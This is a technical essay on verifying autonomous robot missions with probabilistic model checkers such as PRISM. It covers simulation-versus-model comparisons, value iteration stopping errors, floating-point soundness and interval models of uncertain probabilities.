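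Commands in different modules are also alternatives for the same step, unless they share a label that makes the modules move together. Zhao and colleagues print their wind commands without labels. If the model ran as printed, each step would be a wind step or a drone step with equal probability, and the wind might have several chances to change before an action, or none. The probability that the wind differs at the next action would fall from 0.1 to 0.083 in the steadier setting and from 0.3 to 0.19 in the other. In the study's printed run, the wind changes in the same step as the drone's action, so the full code presumably links the two.

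### The Glasgow quadrotor, simulated and checked

Researchers in Glasgow built two models of one drone mission, which allows a direct comparison between giving an uncertainty a probability and leaving it open. *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) describes the mission. A quadrotor searches a laboratory floor of 4 by 7 metres for objects, carries each one to a drop site, and recharges when its battery is low. The mission succeeds if the drone delivers every object and returns to base.

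The first model is a detailed simulation of the drone's flight, camera and gripper. It gives every uncertainty a probability. The objects lie at random positions, an actuator fault (the loss of a rotor) occurs with probability 0.01 per minute, and a gripper fault with probability 0.05 per minute. The second model is an MDP for PRISM, in which the drone moves across a grid at one square per second. It also includes random faults, but leaves the duration of some actions open.

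In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues checked a separate MDP of about 200,000 states for each of the 378 ways to place two objects on a grid of 28 squares, then averaged the results. This treats all placements as equally likely, while the model leaves the durations open. If the researchers had left the positions open too, the lower limit would have come from the worst placement instead of the average over all placements.

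| | 2,000 simulated missions | MDP, minimum to maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.875 | 0.661 to 0.891 |
| Probability of an actuator fault | 0.0335 | 0.018 to 0.041 |
| Average mission time (seconds) | 137.2 | 101.3 to 223.7 |

(At one point the paper's text puts the success rate at almost 80%, but its table of results and its comparison with PRISM both give 0.875.)

All three simulated values lie within the MDP's ranges, but the two models can still lead to different verdicts. Allowing for sampling error, the simulated success probability is between about 0.86 and 0.89, so a requirement of 0.85 passes. In the MDP, the same requirement fails if it must hold for every possible duration. A requirement of 0.9 fails in both models.

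### How rounding widens the range

In small simulations of single actions, grasping or releasing an object took 0.01 seconds. The MDP counts time in whole seconds, so it lets each of these actions take either 0 or 1 second and leaves the choice open. A 0-second action uses no charge and carries no risk of an actuator fault, while a 1-second action takes a hundred times longer than in the simulations. PRISM finds the combination of choices that gives the most extreme result, so the rounding errors add up instead of cancelling out.

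Ireland and colleagues suggest that the zeros partly explain the wide ranges. The drone in the MDP can repeat certain actions without adding to the mission time, which the simulated drone can't do. But if nothing goes wrong, grasping and releasing two objects takes only four such actions, or at most 4 seconds. The range for the mission time is 122 seconds wide, so most of it must have other causes, presumably the rounding of other actions' times and the extra recharges needed when those actions take longer.

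The companion paper, *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM*, also replaces the open choice with a uniform random one. The checker then returns a single probability of success by each deadline, which is easier to compare with a requirement. But for grasping, an equal chance of 0 and 1 second gives an average of 0.5 seconds, 50 times the simulated value. Giving the longer duration a probability of 0.01 would match the simulation much better.

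Whether the open durations matter also depends on the property being checked. In the companion paper's mission with three objects, the probability that the drone misses an object ranges from 0.18 to 0.26, which accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty about success. The probability of an emergency landing lies between 0.055 and 0.063, so the mission would meet a limit of 0.07 even without more precise timing.

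A practical reason to accept these ranges is that model checking is much faster than simulation. Simulating 10,000 runs of that mission takes over two weeks, at about two minutes per run, while PRISM needs less than half an hour to build the model and check a property.

### What the agreement validates

The MDP's range for the probability of an actuator fault adds little information to its range for mission time, because the drone has a 0.00018 chance of an actuator fault in each second. Over the shortest expected mission of 101.3 seconds, this gives a fault probability of 0.018, which is the lower limit of the range. Over the longest, it gives about 0.04, close to the upper limit of 0.041. The comparison therefore has fewer independent checks than the table suggests.

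At the same rate, a 137.2-second mission would have a fault probability of about 0.024, but the simulation gave 0.0335. A gap this large would be unusual by chance in 2,000 missions. Each simulated value lies within its own range, but apparently no choice of durations in the MDP would produce both. Comparing the values together would have been a stricter test than comparing them separately.

The two models also share their assumptions about faults. If the real gripper failed five times as often as assumed, both would be wrong in the same way and could still agree. The comparison does test the simplification from continuous flight to a grid with whole seconds, but wide ranges make that test easy to pass.

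The comparison also can't show the effect of anything that both models leave out. In the simulation, carrying a 0.4-kilogram object doesn't change how the 1.5-kilogram drone flies. The drone recognises every fault immediately, there are no air disturbances, and a falling battery voltage doesn't weaken the rotors. Ireland and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that the gripper on a real drone would block the camera's view of the object below it.

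The simulation was probably more useful for finding out what a model should include. Early runs produced events the controller couldn't respond to, so the researchers added new modes, such as one for finding a dropped object again. Later runs showed that the drone could miss objects in the corners of the room. It also ignores anything near the drop site, so if an object starts there, the drone searches the whole room and wrongly treats the mission as failed. Actuator faults explain only about a quarter of the failed missions.

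### When the controller makes the open choices

In the group's later work, Giaquinta and colleagues leave open the controller's choice of when to recharge and use PRISM to look for the policy with the shortest expected mission time. The earlier controller waits until the battery falls to a fixed level. In one example, recharging while the drone is near the base instead cuts the expected time from 252 to 147 seconds and raises the success probability from 0.956 to 0.975.

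To do this, the researchers had to remove the open durations. An ordinary MDP doesn't distinguish the controller's choices from the environment's. If PRISM minimised mission time over both, it would choose the best route and also the most favourable duration for every action.

Suppose the three-leg robot may take either its usual route, with the energy used on each leg left open, or a sheltered route that succeeds with probability 0.9 in any wind. The operator needs the highest success probability that the robot can guarantee, which is 0.9. PRISM instead computes a maximum of 1, by combining the usual route with favourable wind, and a minimum of 0, by combining that route with bad wind. A stochastic game gives 0.9 because it treats the robot and the environment as players with opposite aims. Giaquinta and colleagues considered such games, but the available software couldn't handle models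 as large as theirs.

In a model with fixed object positions, a policy can use those positions, so a controller free to choose its search path would fly straight to the objects. (Using the positions may also have improved the recharging decisions above.) The researchers therefore gave the positions probabilities. If $k$ objects remain in $n$ unexplored squares, the next unexplored square contains one with probability $k/n$.

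The probability that the next unexplored square contains the object rises as the search goes on, so the squares are not independent. If a model gave each of 16 squares a separate 1/16 chance of containing the single object, 36% of complete searches would find nothing. To avoid this, the model has to record which squares the drone has explored, which takes many states. A search for one object has about 403,000 states on a four-by-four grid and 65 million on a six-by-four grid.

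In *Collaborative Models for Autonomous Systems Controller Synthesis*, Fraser, Giaquinta and colleagues put one of these policies back into the detailed simulation and ran 4,000 missions with it and 4,000 with the original search pattern, on a five-by-five grid with three objects.

| | Original pattern | Synthesised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average mission time (seconds) | 178.4 | 139.1 |
| Average battery use | 100.1 | 75.3 |
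| Missions with an actuator fault | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Successful missions | 69.7% | 63.3% |

The policy saved time and energy, as intended, but more missions failed, partly because the MDP had no gripper faults or similar random events. The researchers had shortened the policy from about 400 million entries to about 4,000 by keeping only the states that the drone could reach in the MDP. In 332 of the simulated missions, the drone reached a state with no entry, and all of these count as failures in the 63.3% figure.

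In a second version, the drone returns to the original pattern when this happens. Fraser and colleagues list the same success rate for it, but the failure rates in their table add to only 32.8%, which would make the success rate 67.2%, still below that of the original pattern.

Leaving an event out of a model gives it a probability of zero, even if the modeller didn't intend that. In *SkiNet-Sim* (2026), for example, a four-legged Spot robot inspects an underground site. With the tool's default settings, none of the robot's skills can fail, so the mission can always reach success. The modeller has to enable failures before checking their effects.

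### Comparisons with real robots

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) provides a more direct test, because it compares three kinds of evidence about a robot that hands objects to people. PRISM calculated a success probability of 0.99999. In simulation, 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. The real robot, working with ten volunteers, succeeded in 88 of 100.

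The simulation was too pessimistic because its robot dropped objects far too often. PRISM's model was also flawed, because it left out grip failures and treated sensor readings as independent. The robot releases an object only when its sensors confirm that the person is looking at it, has a hand in the right place and is pulling. If a sensor wrongly reported a problem, the modelled robot took another reading, and could keep doing so for up to 100 seconds. Because the readings were treated as independent, it was almost certain to get a correct one eventually.

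In the experiments, the pressure sensor failed in 7.1% of handovers and the location sensor in 3.1%. Even with these measured rates, the modelled success probability was above 0.99999, because the model applied them to each reading separately. But the pressure failures occurred when a volunteer pulled more gently than usual, so a second reading of the same pull would probably fail too. Allowing each sensor only one reading per handover reduced the probability to $0.929 \times 0.969 = 0.900$.

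| Version of the PRISM model | Probability of a successful handover |
|---|---|
| Estimated sensor reliability, repeated readings | 0.99999 |
| Measured sensor reliability, repeated readings | 0.99999 |
| Measured sensor reliability, one reading each | 0.900 |
| With grip failures (2%) added | 0.882 |
| With failures of the motion planner (0.2%) added | 0.880 |

One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed. The first two versions met it, and the other three did not. Changing the dependence between readings was enough to reverse the verdict, even though the measured failure rates stayed the same. All five versions met a looser requirement of 60%.

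The agreement between the model's final 0.880 and the robot's 88% is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. The sensor and grip failure rates came from the same 100 handovers as the 88%, so a model that combined them correctly was bound to return a similar number. Webster and colleagues also adjusted the simulation to match those experiments, and it then gave 87.8%. Tests with a new group of volunteers would show how well either model predicts.

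The model includes planner failures because the robot's software crashed in one of 500 runs of the adjusted simulation. The software never crashed in the 100 real handovers and may never do so on the real robot, but the researchers kept the failure in the model as a precaution.

Building a model from simulation data can hide dependence in another way. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, studied five robots that move carriers around a cloakroom. They simulated the task 1,000 times with simple physics and ten times with realistic physics, then averaged each set of runs to get the numbers for their PRISM models. Such an average shows how often robots are in a given state at each moment, but not whether the bad moments tend to occur in the same run. For the three-leg mission, it would show that 20% of legs use a lot of energy, but not how the legs' energy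 use is related.

The models' numbers come from the simulations, so agreement between the two can't confirm them. The researchers therefore also ran experiments with real robots in an arena. The robots in the realistic simulation use the same code as the physical ones, which removes one possible reason for their results to differ.

Real-world tests are often much smaller than the simulations they are meant to support. *ROVER* (2025), which uses a different kind of verification, tested a wheeled TurtleBot3 before and after improving its controller. It reports that both controllers reached the goal and that the improved one took a smoother path. To fit indoors, the test used a quarter of the scenario's original size and half the robot's original speed. Even so, the real robot turned more often than the simulated one. Extra turns could matter for a robot with little energy to spare, because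 they would probably raise energy use on all legs of a mission together.

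## Does the number returned answer the question that was meant?

Two engineers using the same model can still get different verdicts if they write the requirement differently or if one uses a solver that stops too early.

### Average energy and the risk of running out

The three-leg mission uses 3.6 units of energy on average, so it meets a requirement that expected energy stay within a budget of 4 units. However, 10.4% of missions run out of energy, or 20% if the same wind lasts throughout. The average alone implies only that at most 72% of missions need 5 units or more.

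*Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) uses a requirement of this kind for an underwater robot that cleans the mooring chains of wind turbines. The robot's expected energy consumption must not exceed the energy it has left. If the two are equal, the requirement is met, but about half of such missions would run out of energy if consumption is as likely to be above the average as below it. The robot repeats the check before each cleaning attempt, so it can make up for using too much energy on one chain by skipping a later one, but it can't do this after the last chain.

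Minimising average energy use can also lead to a less reliable route. Suppose the three-leg robot has an alternative route that always uses 4 units. A planner that minimises expected energy picks the usual route, which uses 3.6 units on average, even though the alternative never fails with a 4-unit battery.

### Budgets and quantiles

A cost-bounded query avoids this problem by returning the probability of reaching the goal before a reward such as energy exceeds a limit. With a limit of 4 units, this probability is 0.896 for the usual route and 1 for the alternative. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (2016) explains that the best policy for such a query may depend on how much the robot has used so far.

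An engineer who is still choosing a battery can turn the question round and ask for the smallest budget that gives a required probability of success. This is a quantile. For the three-leg robot, the quantiles depend on how many legs it has to complete:

| Legs to complete | Budget for 75% | Budget for 95% | Budget for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

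Energy-utility quantiles relate energy to useful work. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention them in their 2025 survey as a tool for weighing performance against reliability in multi-core processors, and Hensel and colleagues cite work on computing quantiles with PRISM.

Missions often have several limits. If the robot stays within its energy budget with probability 0.896 and within its time limit with probability 0.9, the probability that it meets both could be anywhere from 0.796 to 0.896, so two separate queries can't determine whether it meets both with probability at least 0.85. Fu (2013), in *Maximal Cost-Bounded Reachability Probability on Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes*, gives a numerical method for several limits in continuous time, and *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* lists later work on trade-offs between limits.

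A limit on total energy makes sense only for a robot that doesn't recharge. The wind-farm drone does recharge, so the model's state has to include the battery's charge to check whether any single trip needs more than a full battery.

### How long does a mission take if it may fail?

For a mission that can fail, even an average needs a careful definition. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, use the standard convention that a run which never reaches its goal has infinite cost. A single failure in a million missions then makes the expected cost of reaching the goal infinite. The three-leg mission has at least four candidates for its "expected energy":

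| What the average covers | Expected energy (units) |
|---|---|
| Energy until the robot finishes, 4-unit battery | infinite |
| Energy until it finishes or fails, 4-unit battery | 3.49 |
| Successful missions only, 4-unit battery | 3.43 |
| All missions, battery of 6 units or more | 3.6 |

The second row assumes that a failed mission drains the battery. The third figure is the expected energy use given success, $(0.512 \times 3 + 0.384 \times 4)/0.896$. It is lower than 3.6 because it excludes missions with two or more high-energy legs. Among successful missions, one leg in seven is high-energy, instead of one in five. An engineer who estimated energy use only from the logs of robots that came back would underestimate it for the same reason.

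Zhao and colleagues met this problem in the wind-farm study. PRISM could compute an expected time only up to an event that is certain to happen, so they used the query `R{"mt"}=? [ F (s=7)|(s=6) ]`, where state 7 is success and state 6 is an empty battery. The vertical bar means "or" here, not "given" as in probability theory, so the result is an average over both successful and failed missions. They write that they report such times only where failures are too rare to matter, but about a tenth of missions fail with the 25% reserve.

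How much does this distort the comparison between the two reserves? Let $T_s$ be the average time of a successful mission with the 25% reserve and $T_f$ that of a failed one. In the steadier wind,

$$0.91\,T_s + 0.09\,T_f = 3{,}886 \text{ minutes}.$$

Since $T_f$ can't be negative, $T_s$ is at most 3,886/0.91, or 4,270 minutes. If failed missions are no longer than successful ones on average, $T_s$ is at least 3,886 minutes. Both are below the 4,700 minutes for the 30% reserve, so the ranking doesn't change. In the changeable wind, the upper limit is about 6,320 minutes, compared with 7,483 for the safer rule.

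The size of the advantage is less certain. Most failures probably happen on one dangerous trip near the start of the mission, which would put $T_s$ close to its upper limit. For example, if failed missions last five hours on average, successful ones take 4,241 minutes, and the riskier reserve saves about 460 minutes instead of the 814 implied by the published figures.

An operator probably cares most about how long it takes to inspect the whole farm, even if drones are lost along the way. If a new drone replaces a lost one at once and starts again from the first turbine, the inspection takes 4,270 minutes on average, the same as the upper limit. On average, about 0.1 drones are lost per completed inspection, so if a replacement takes more than about three days to arrive, the 30% reserve is faster as well as safer.

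### What counts as success

The only failure state in the wind-farm study is named for an empty battery, but it covers two outcomes. The drone enters it when its battery runs out in flight, and also when it sits fully charged at its base and predicts that even a full battery isn't enough for the next inspection. The operator may lose the drone in the first case but faces a delay in the second. The second case doesn't arise with an 11 Ah battery, because a full charge always covers the next inspection in the calm air that the drone needs for take-off. For the smallest batteries in the study, a low success probability may partly reflect drones that are safe on the ground.

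The wording and formula of one requirement for the underwater robot also differ. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues say the probability of mission failure must not exceed 5%, but the formula covers only catastrophic damage during cleaning. A robot that ran out of energy on the way home would not count as a failure.

A change to the controller can make one kind of success more likely and another less likely, so reporting only one of the two probabilities can mislead. Suppose the three-leg robot, with its 4-unit battery, can stop at a safe landing site before the last leg and does so whenever it has fewer than 2 units left. It then never runs out of energy in flight, so its success probability, as the wind-farm study defines it, rises from 0.896 to 1. But it completes the last leg only if the first two used no more than 2 units in total, so the probability of finishing the mission falls from 0.896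 to 0.64.

### Worst cases and deadlines

If a model has open choices, the usual rule, given by Hartmanns (2021) in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, is to compute the minimum probability for an "at least" bound and the maximum for an "at most" bound, because the requirement must hold under every policy. In a numerical query, the engineer chooses between them by writing `Pmin=?` or `Pmax=?`. `Pmax=?` for a mission's success gives the best case, even if the weather makes the choices.

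The requirements "succeeds with probability at least 0.95" and "runs out with probability at most 0.05" are equivalent only if every mission either succeeds or runs out of energy. With the wind left open and a 30% reserve, the wind-farm drone never runs out of energy but may never finish, so it passes the second requirement and fails the first.

Even a success probability of 1 may be of little use without a deadline. The wind-farm mission takes more than three days on average, and an operator with a four-day weather window would want the probability of finishing within it. A cost-bounded query with minutes as the cost would give that probability, but a step limit such as `F<=400` wouldn't, because the steps in that model differ so much in length.

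### How value iteration works, and when it stops

Step limits are closely connected to how the solver works. The most common method in probabilistic model checkers is value iteration. In their 2022 survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues attribute its popularity to its speed and ability to handle large models. To compute a success probability, it starts with a value of 1 for the goal and 0 for every other state. It then sweeps through the model repeatedly, replacing each state's value with the weighted average of its successors' values (or the best or worst such average, if choices are open).

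For the three-leg mission, the first sweep gives the correct values for states with one leg left, the second for two legs and the third for the start. A fourth sweep changes nothing. In a model with loops, the values may keep rising for ever. Suppose a robot trying to dock succeeds with probability 0.3 at each attempt, crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise tries again. Its chance of docking in the end is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The "from below" column shows value iteration's successive results:

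| Sweep | From below | Change since last sweep | From above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.180 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 0.588 | 0.108 | 0.804 |
| 4 | 0.653 | 0.065 | 0.782 |
| 5 | 0.692 | 0.039 | 0.769 |
| 6 | 0.715 | 0.023 | 0.762 |

After five sweeps the value is 0.692, which is exactly the probability of docking within five attempts. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, prove that, in general, $n$ sweeps of value iteration give the probability of reaching the goal within $n$ steps. If a solver stops early, its result is therefore the correct probability of reaching the goal by a deadline that nobody chose.

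The usual rule is to stop when a sweep changes every value by less than some threshold. PRISM's manual gives a default of $10^{-6}$, measured relative to the size of the values. But a small change doesn't mean that the value is near its limit. With a threshold of 0.05, the docking calculation stops after the fifth sweep, 0.058 short of the true value, and gives the wrong verdict that the robot fails a requirement of 0.7.

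If each sweep closes a fraction $q$ of the remaining gap, the final error is $(1-q)/q$ times the last change. For the docking robot, $q$ is 0.4, so the error is 1.5 times the last change, which the default threshold would make negligible. The error can be significant when convergence is very slow. If $q$ were 0.0001, the error would be about 10,000 times the last change, or 0.01 with a threshold of $10^{-6}$.

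Haddad and Monmege constructed an extreme case. In a version for robots, a robot starts in the middle of a corridor, with a charger ten steps away on one side and a trap ten steps away on the other. Its first step is equally likely to go either way. After that, each step has an even chance of taking it further in the same direction and an even chance of sending it back to the middle. By symmetry, it reaches the charger with probability 0.5. They ran PRISM with a threshold of 0.001:

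| Method | Sweeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, absolute change | 10 | 0.000977 |
| Value iteration, relative change | 780 | 0.198 |
| Interval iteration (their own program) | 10,548 | 0.4995 to 0.5005 |

PRISM reported that value iteration had converged and gave no warning. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues repeated the test on a version with 41 states. PRISM returned about 0.194, and another checker, MRMC, returned 0.

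These errors are all underestimates, because value iteration approaches the true value from below. Underestimating the probability of success is at least cautious. But underestimating the probability of an empty battery, or a mission's expected energy use, makes the robot look safer or more efficient than it is.

### Closing in from both sides

Interval iteration runs a second calculation that starts too high, with a value of 1 for every state that might still reach the goal, and works down. The true value always lies between the two results, so the solver can stop when the gap between them falls below a chosen threshold. For the docking robot and a threshold of 0.05, this takes six sweeps and gives a range of 0.715 to 0.762. The whole range is above 0.7, so the robot meets the requirement.

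Before using this method, the solver has to merge states that the robot can move between indefinitely, such as two rooms. Otherwise each room's value of 1 keeps the other's at 1, and the upper calculation never comes down. Expected time and energy have no natural upper limit like 1, so Baier and colleagues compute one from bounds on how often a run can return to the same state. Their limits are sometimes too high by many orders of magnitude, but the number of sweeps increases by a much smaller factor.

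*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) proposes a way to get an upper limit with less computation. Hartmanns and Kaminski propose another, in which they let ordinary value iteration finish, add a small margin to its result, and test whether the sum is a valid upper limit. In their example, the true value is 0.5 and value iteration stops at 0.42. They try 0.47, but the next sweep raises it to 0.476, so they reject it and continue value iteration with a smaller stopping threshold. When it stops at 0.474, they try 0.524. The next sweep lowers this to 0.519 and raises no other state's upper value, which proves that the true value is no higher than 0.519.

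Baier and colleagues also checked how often value iteration is inaccurate on ordinary models. With an absolute threshold of $10^{-6}$, 67 of 294 benchmark results had errors larger than the threshold, but none above 0.01. Outside the benchmarks, they came across a simplified model of an error handler that nobody had designed to cause trouble. Value iteration gave 0.329 for this model, and interval iteration gave 0.687.

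### Rounding inside the computer

Even a sound method can return a wrong verdict, because computers store most probabilities only approximately. In Hartmanns's example, 1/10 becomes roughly 0.1000000015 in single precision. An American Patriot missile battery calculated time with a rounded value of 1/10. After it had run continuously for 100 hours in 1991 or 1992 (accounts differ), the accumulated error shifted its estimate of an incoming missile's position by more than half a kilometre, and 28 people died.

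To test model checkers, Hartmanns used a small model in which the probability of reaching a certain state is $0.5 + 10^{-18}$. The requirement is that this probability be at most 0.5, so the model should fail. PRISM passed it in its default configuration, and so did Storm, even with its option for sound results. Both gave the right verdict when using exact fractions, but exact arithmetic is practical only for relatively small models.

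A difference of $10^{-18}$ has no practical meaning for a robot, but ordinary probabilities can produce numbers that small. For example, the probability that the docking robot retries 81 times in a row is about $10^{-18}$. Hartmanns's remedy is to round every step of the lower calculation down and every step of the upper calculation up, so that the range always contains the true value. If the required bound falls inside the range, the right verdict is "unknown". As far as Hartmanns could tell in 2021, none of the tools PRISM, Storm and mcsta checked for this.

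The programs that implement these methods, and the proofs behind them, can also contain mistakes. Fu corrected a fundamental error in an earlier thesis on time-bounded probabilities. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration omits something, which affects one of 78 benchmark models. It also reports that mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards never converges on some inputs.

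Kohlen and colleagues therefore wrote a version of interval iteration and used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that its results are correct lower and upper limits. The proof covers everything from the mathematics of MDPs to low-level code with directed rounding. They built the program into mcsta and ran it on 49 benchmark problems with between 1 million and 100 million states. It was about as fast as the unverified versions, and every run finished within ten minutes.

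The guarantee covers probabilities of reaching a goal, not expected time or energy. It also depends on the rest of mcsta reading the model and merging states correctly. Alternatively, a small, separate program can check each result afterwards if the solver supplies a certificate with its answer. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) develops such certificates for both reachability probabilities and expected values.

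### How much this matters for a robot mission

For most mission models, the solver probably causes much less error than the property. The wind-farm model has roughly 110,000 states and few opportunities for slow loops, because flying uses up charge and each recharge adds one to a counter. The drone can therefore hardly return to an earlier state, except perhaps while waiting for calm air. Without loops, value iteration is exact after a limited number of sweeps, apart from rounding. Before iterating, checkers can also identify states with a probability of exactly 0 or 1 by looking only at which transitions exist, so the success probability of 1 with the 30% reserve needs no iteration.

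But when a robot patrols for months, or waits for a rare event while a small risk of failure builds up, each sweep may close only a tiny fraction of the gap. Interval iteration is then worth the extra computing time. Kohlen and colleagues' program handles models hundreds of times larger than the wind farm's within minutes, so time is rarely a good reason to avoid interval iteration. According to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, the user can select this method, and the solver then compares the values from below and above.

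When a failure probability is very small, a sound method also needs a suitable stopping threshold. The satellite battery has a $1.7 \times 10^{-10}$ chance of running out within a year. Interval iteration with an absolute threshold of $10^{-6}$ could stop at a range of 0 to $10^{-6}$, which would be correct but too wide to show whether the battery meets a limit of one in a billion. A relative threshold would keep the solver running until it had the first few digits of the answer.

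## Where do the probabilities come from, and how is doubt about them carried into the verdict?

A solver can compute the three-leg mission's success probability to nine decimal places, but the answer is only as good as the 0.2 that somebody entered for an expensive leg. That number involves two kinds of uncertainty. Whether the next leg will be expensive is a matter of chance, and nobody can predict it even with perfect knowledge of the probability. Whether the probability really is 0.2 is a matter of ignorance, which more data can reduce. (The technical terms are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.)

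Chance and ignorance of the true probability have different effects over many missions. If the probability is exactly 0.2, about 10 missions in 100 fail, and good and bad luck largely cancel out. If it is really 0.3, about 22 in 100 fail, and flying more missions does not lower that rate. An ordinary Markov chain represents the chance but does not represent doubt about the probability itself.

Engineers get the probabilities mainly from logs of the robot at work, data on its components, simulations and expert judgement. Logs describe the right robot, but there are rarely many of them. The sensor failure rates in Webster and colleagues' handover model came from 100 trials. Component data is easier to find but may describe a different component. The wind-farm study, for example, took its fade rate from a much smaller battery. Simulations can produce any amount of data, but errors in the simulation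 carry over into that data, as when the simulated robot dropped objects far too often. For events that nobody has seen, such as a new robot damaging an underwater structure, expert judgement may be the only source.

### What fifty recorded legs can support

Suppose the engineer has logs of 50 legs, 10 of them high-energy. The best single estimate of the probability of a high-energy leg is 10/50, or 0.2, and with it the checker returns 0.896. But a robot with a true probability of 0.15 or 0.3 could have produced the same logs.

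A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in about 95% of cases. For these logs, Wilson's formula, a standard choice, gives an interval from about 0.11 to 0.33 for $q$, the probability of a high-energy leg. The mission with 4 units of energy succeeds with probability $1-3q^2+2q^3$. This falls as $q$ rises, so the upper and lower ends of the interval give the lowest and highest probabilities of success.

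| Legs recorded | Expensive legs | 95% interval for $q$ | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.11 to 0.33 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| 150 | 30 | 0.14 to 0.27 | 0.82 to 0.94 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.17 to 0.24 | 0.86 to 0.93 |

The single estimate is 0.2 in every row, so a checker that uses only the estimate returns 0.896 each time and reports that the mission meets a requirement of 0.85. Only the data in the last row, from 500 legs, support that verdict. None of the three data sets can show whether the mission meets a requirement of 0.9.

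### Putting the range into the model

An interval model has ranges in place of some or all of its probabilities. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), for example, uses a confidence interval for each transition probability that it infers from data on a vision-based system. In PRISM, the main command for the three-leg mission becomes:

```
[] legs>0 & energy>=2 ->
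     [0.6696,0.8876]:(legs'=legs-1)&(energy'=energy-1)
   + [0.1124,0.3304]:(legs'=legs-1)&(energy'=energy-2);
```

According to PRISM's *Uncertain Models*, `Pmin=?` returns the lowest probability that the ranges allow and `Pmax=?` returns the highest. Here these are 0.745 and 0.965. If the robot also has choices, the query needs one part for those choices and another for the uncertain probabilities. `Pmaxmin=?` finds the policy with the highest success probability when the uncertain probabilities take their worst values. This keeps the robot's choices separate from the engineer's ignorance, whereas an ordinary MDP does not separate its two kinds of open choice.

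To find the worst case, the checker treats the uncertain probabilities as the moves of an opponent, called nature in the literature. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Value iteration runs as usual, except that in every sweep nature picks the least favourable probabilities in each state. It first gives every outcome its lower limit, then distributes the remaining probability by raising outcomes to their upper limits, starting with the worst, until none is left.

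Suppose that a leg may be cheap, may be expensive, or may end the mission with a fault, and that the checker has already computed the chance of success after each:

| Outcome | Chance of success afterwards | Range for the outcome | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap leg | 1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Expensive leg | 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Fault | 0 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
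| Overall chance of success | | | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The lower limits add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to distribute. In the worst case, 0.10 of this goes to the fault and the remaining 0.15 to the high-energy leg. The best case uses the same procedure in the opposite order. Each sweep takes only slightly more computation than in an ordinary model.

### One value for the mission, or a new one at every step?

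A range can mean two things. The probability may have one fixed value that the engineer doesn't know, or it may change within the range each time the robot is in that state. The second reading gives nature more freedom, so it might be expected to give wider results. For the probability of eventually reaching a goal, it doesn't. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) proves that both readings give the same verdicts. The robot's prospects from a given state are the same on every visit, so nature has no reason to change a choice that was already the worst. (With a deadline, the time left differs between visits, and the two readings can give different results.)

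This holds only if each state has its own range, independent of the others, but one unknown quantity often affects several states. Suppose a robot flies east and then back west with 3 units of energy. A leg uses 2 units against the wind and 1 unit with it, so the robot fails only if it meets a headwind both ways. On each leg, the wind blows from the east with some fixed probability $p$, between 0.3 and 0.7, and otherwise from the west.

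The probability of failure is $p(1-p)$, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.75 to 0.79. An interval model with a separate range for each leg allows $p$ to be 0.7 on the way out and 0.3 on the way back. This widens the range for success to between 0.51 and 0.91, so the model leaves a requirement of 0.7 undecided even though the robot certainly meets it. Separate ranges don't change the bounds for the ordinary three-leg mission, because a high $q$ lowers the chance of success on every leg.

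Checkers usually assume separate ranges because the calculation is much easier. According to Suilen and colleagues, for one common type of objective, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time with separate ranges but is NP-hard with dependencies between states, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Ranges that start at zero can also change a verdict. Suppose a drone waits for calm air, which arrives at each step with a probability between 0.0001 and 0.1. The drone eventually takes off with probability 1. If the range starts at 0 instead, calm air may never arrive, and the minimum probability of takeoff drops to 0. Suilen and colleagues therefore require a positive lower limit for every possible transition. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that ranges including zero need different algorithms when the requirement is a more complex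 temporal property.

Uncertainty about the probabilities can change the best route as well as the verdict. In PRISM's *Autonomous drone* tutorial, a drone can fly straight past some obstacles or make a detour around them. Each kind of wind disturbance has a probability of about 0.1, but the further right the drone flies, the less precisely the engineer knows this number. At one setting, the range is 0.08 to 0.12 in the first column of the grid and from almost 0 to 0.2 in the fifth. The detour takes the drone further right, where the probabilities are less certain. It is the better choice when the probabilities are known precisely, but when they are uncertain enough, the cautious policy is to fly straight past the obstacles.

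### Learning rates during a mission

The underwater robot in the 2024 work by Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues updates its ranges as it works. It inspects six mooring chains that hold floating wind turbines in place. If marine growth hides a chain, the robot can clean it with a water jet. An attempt may succeed, fail, or damage the chain or the robot. After a failed attempt, the robot either tries again or moves on to the next chain.

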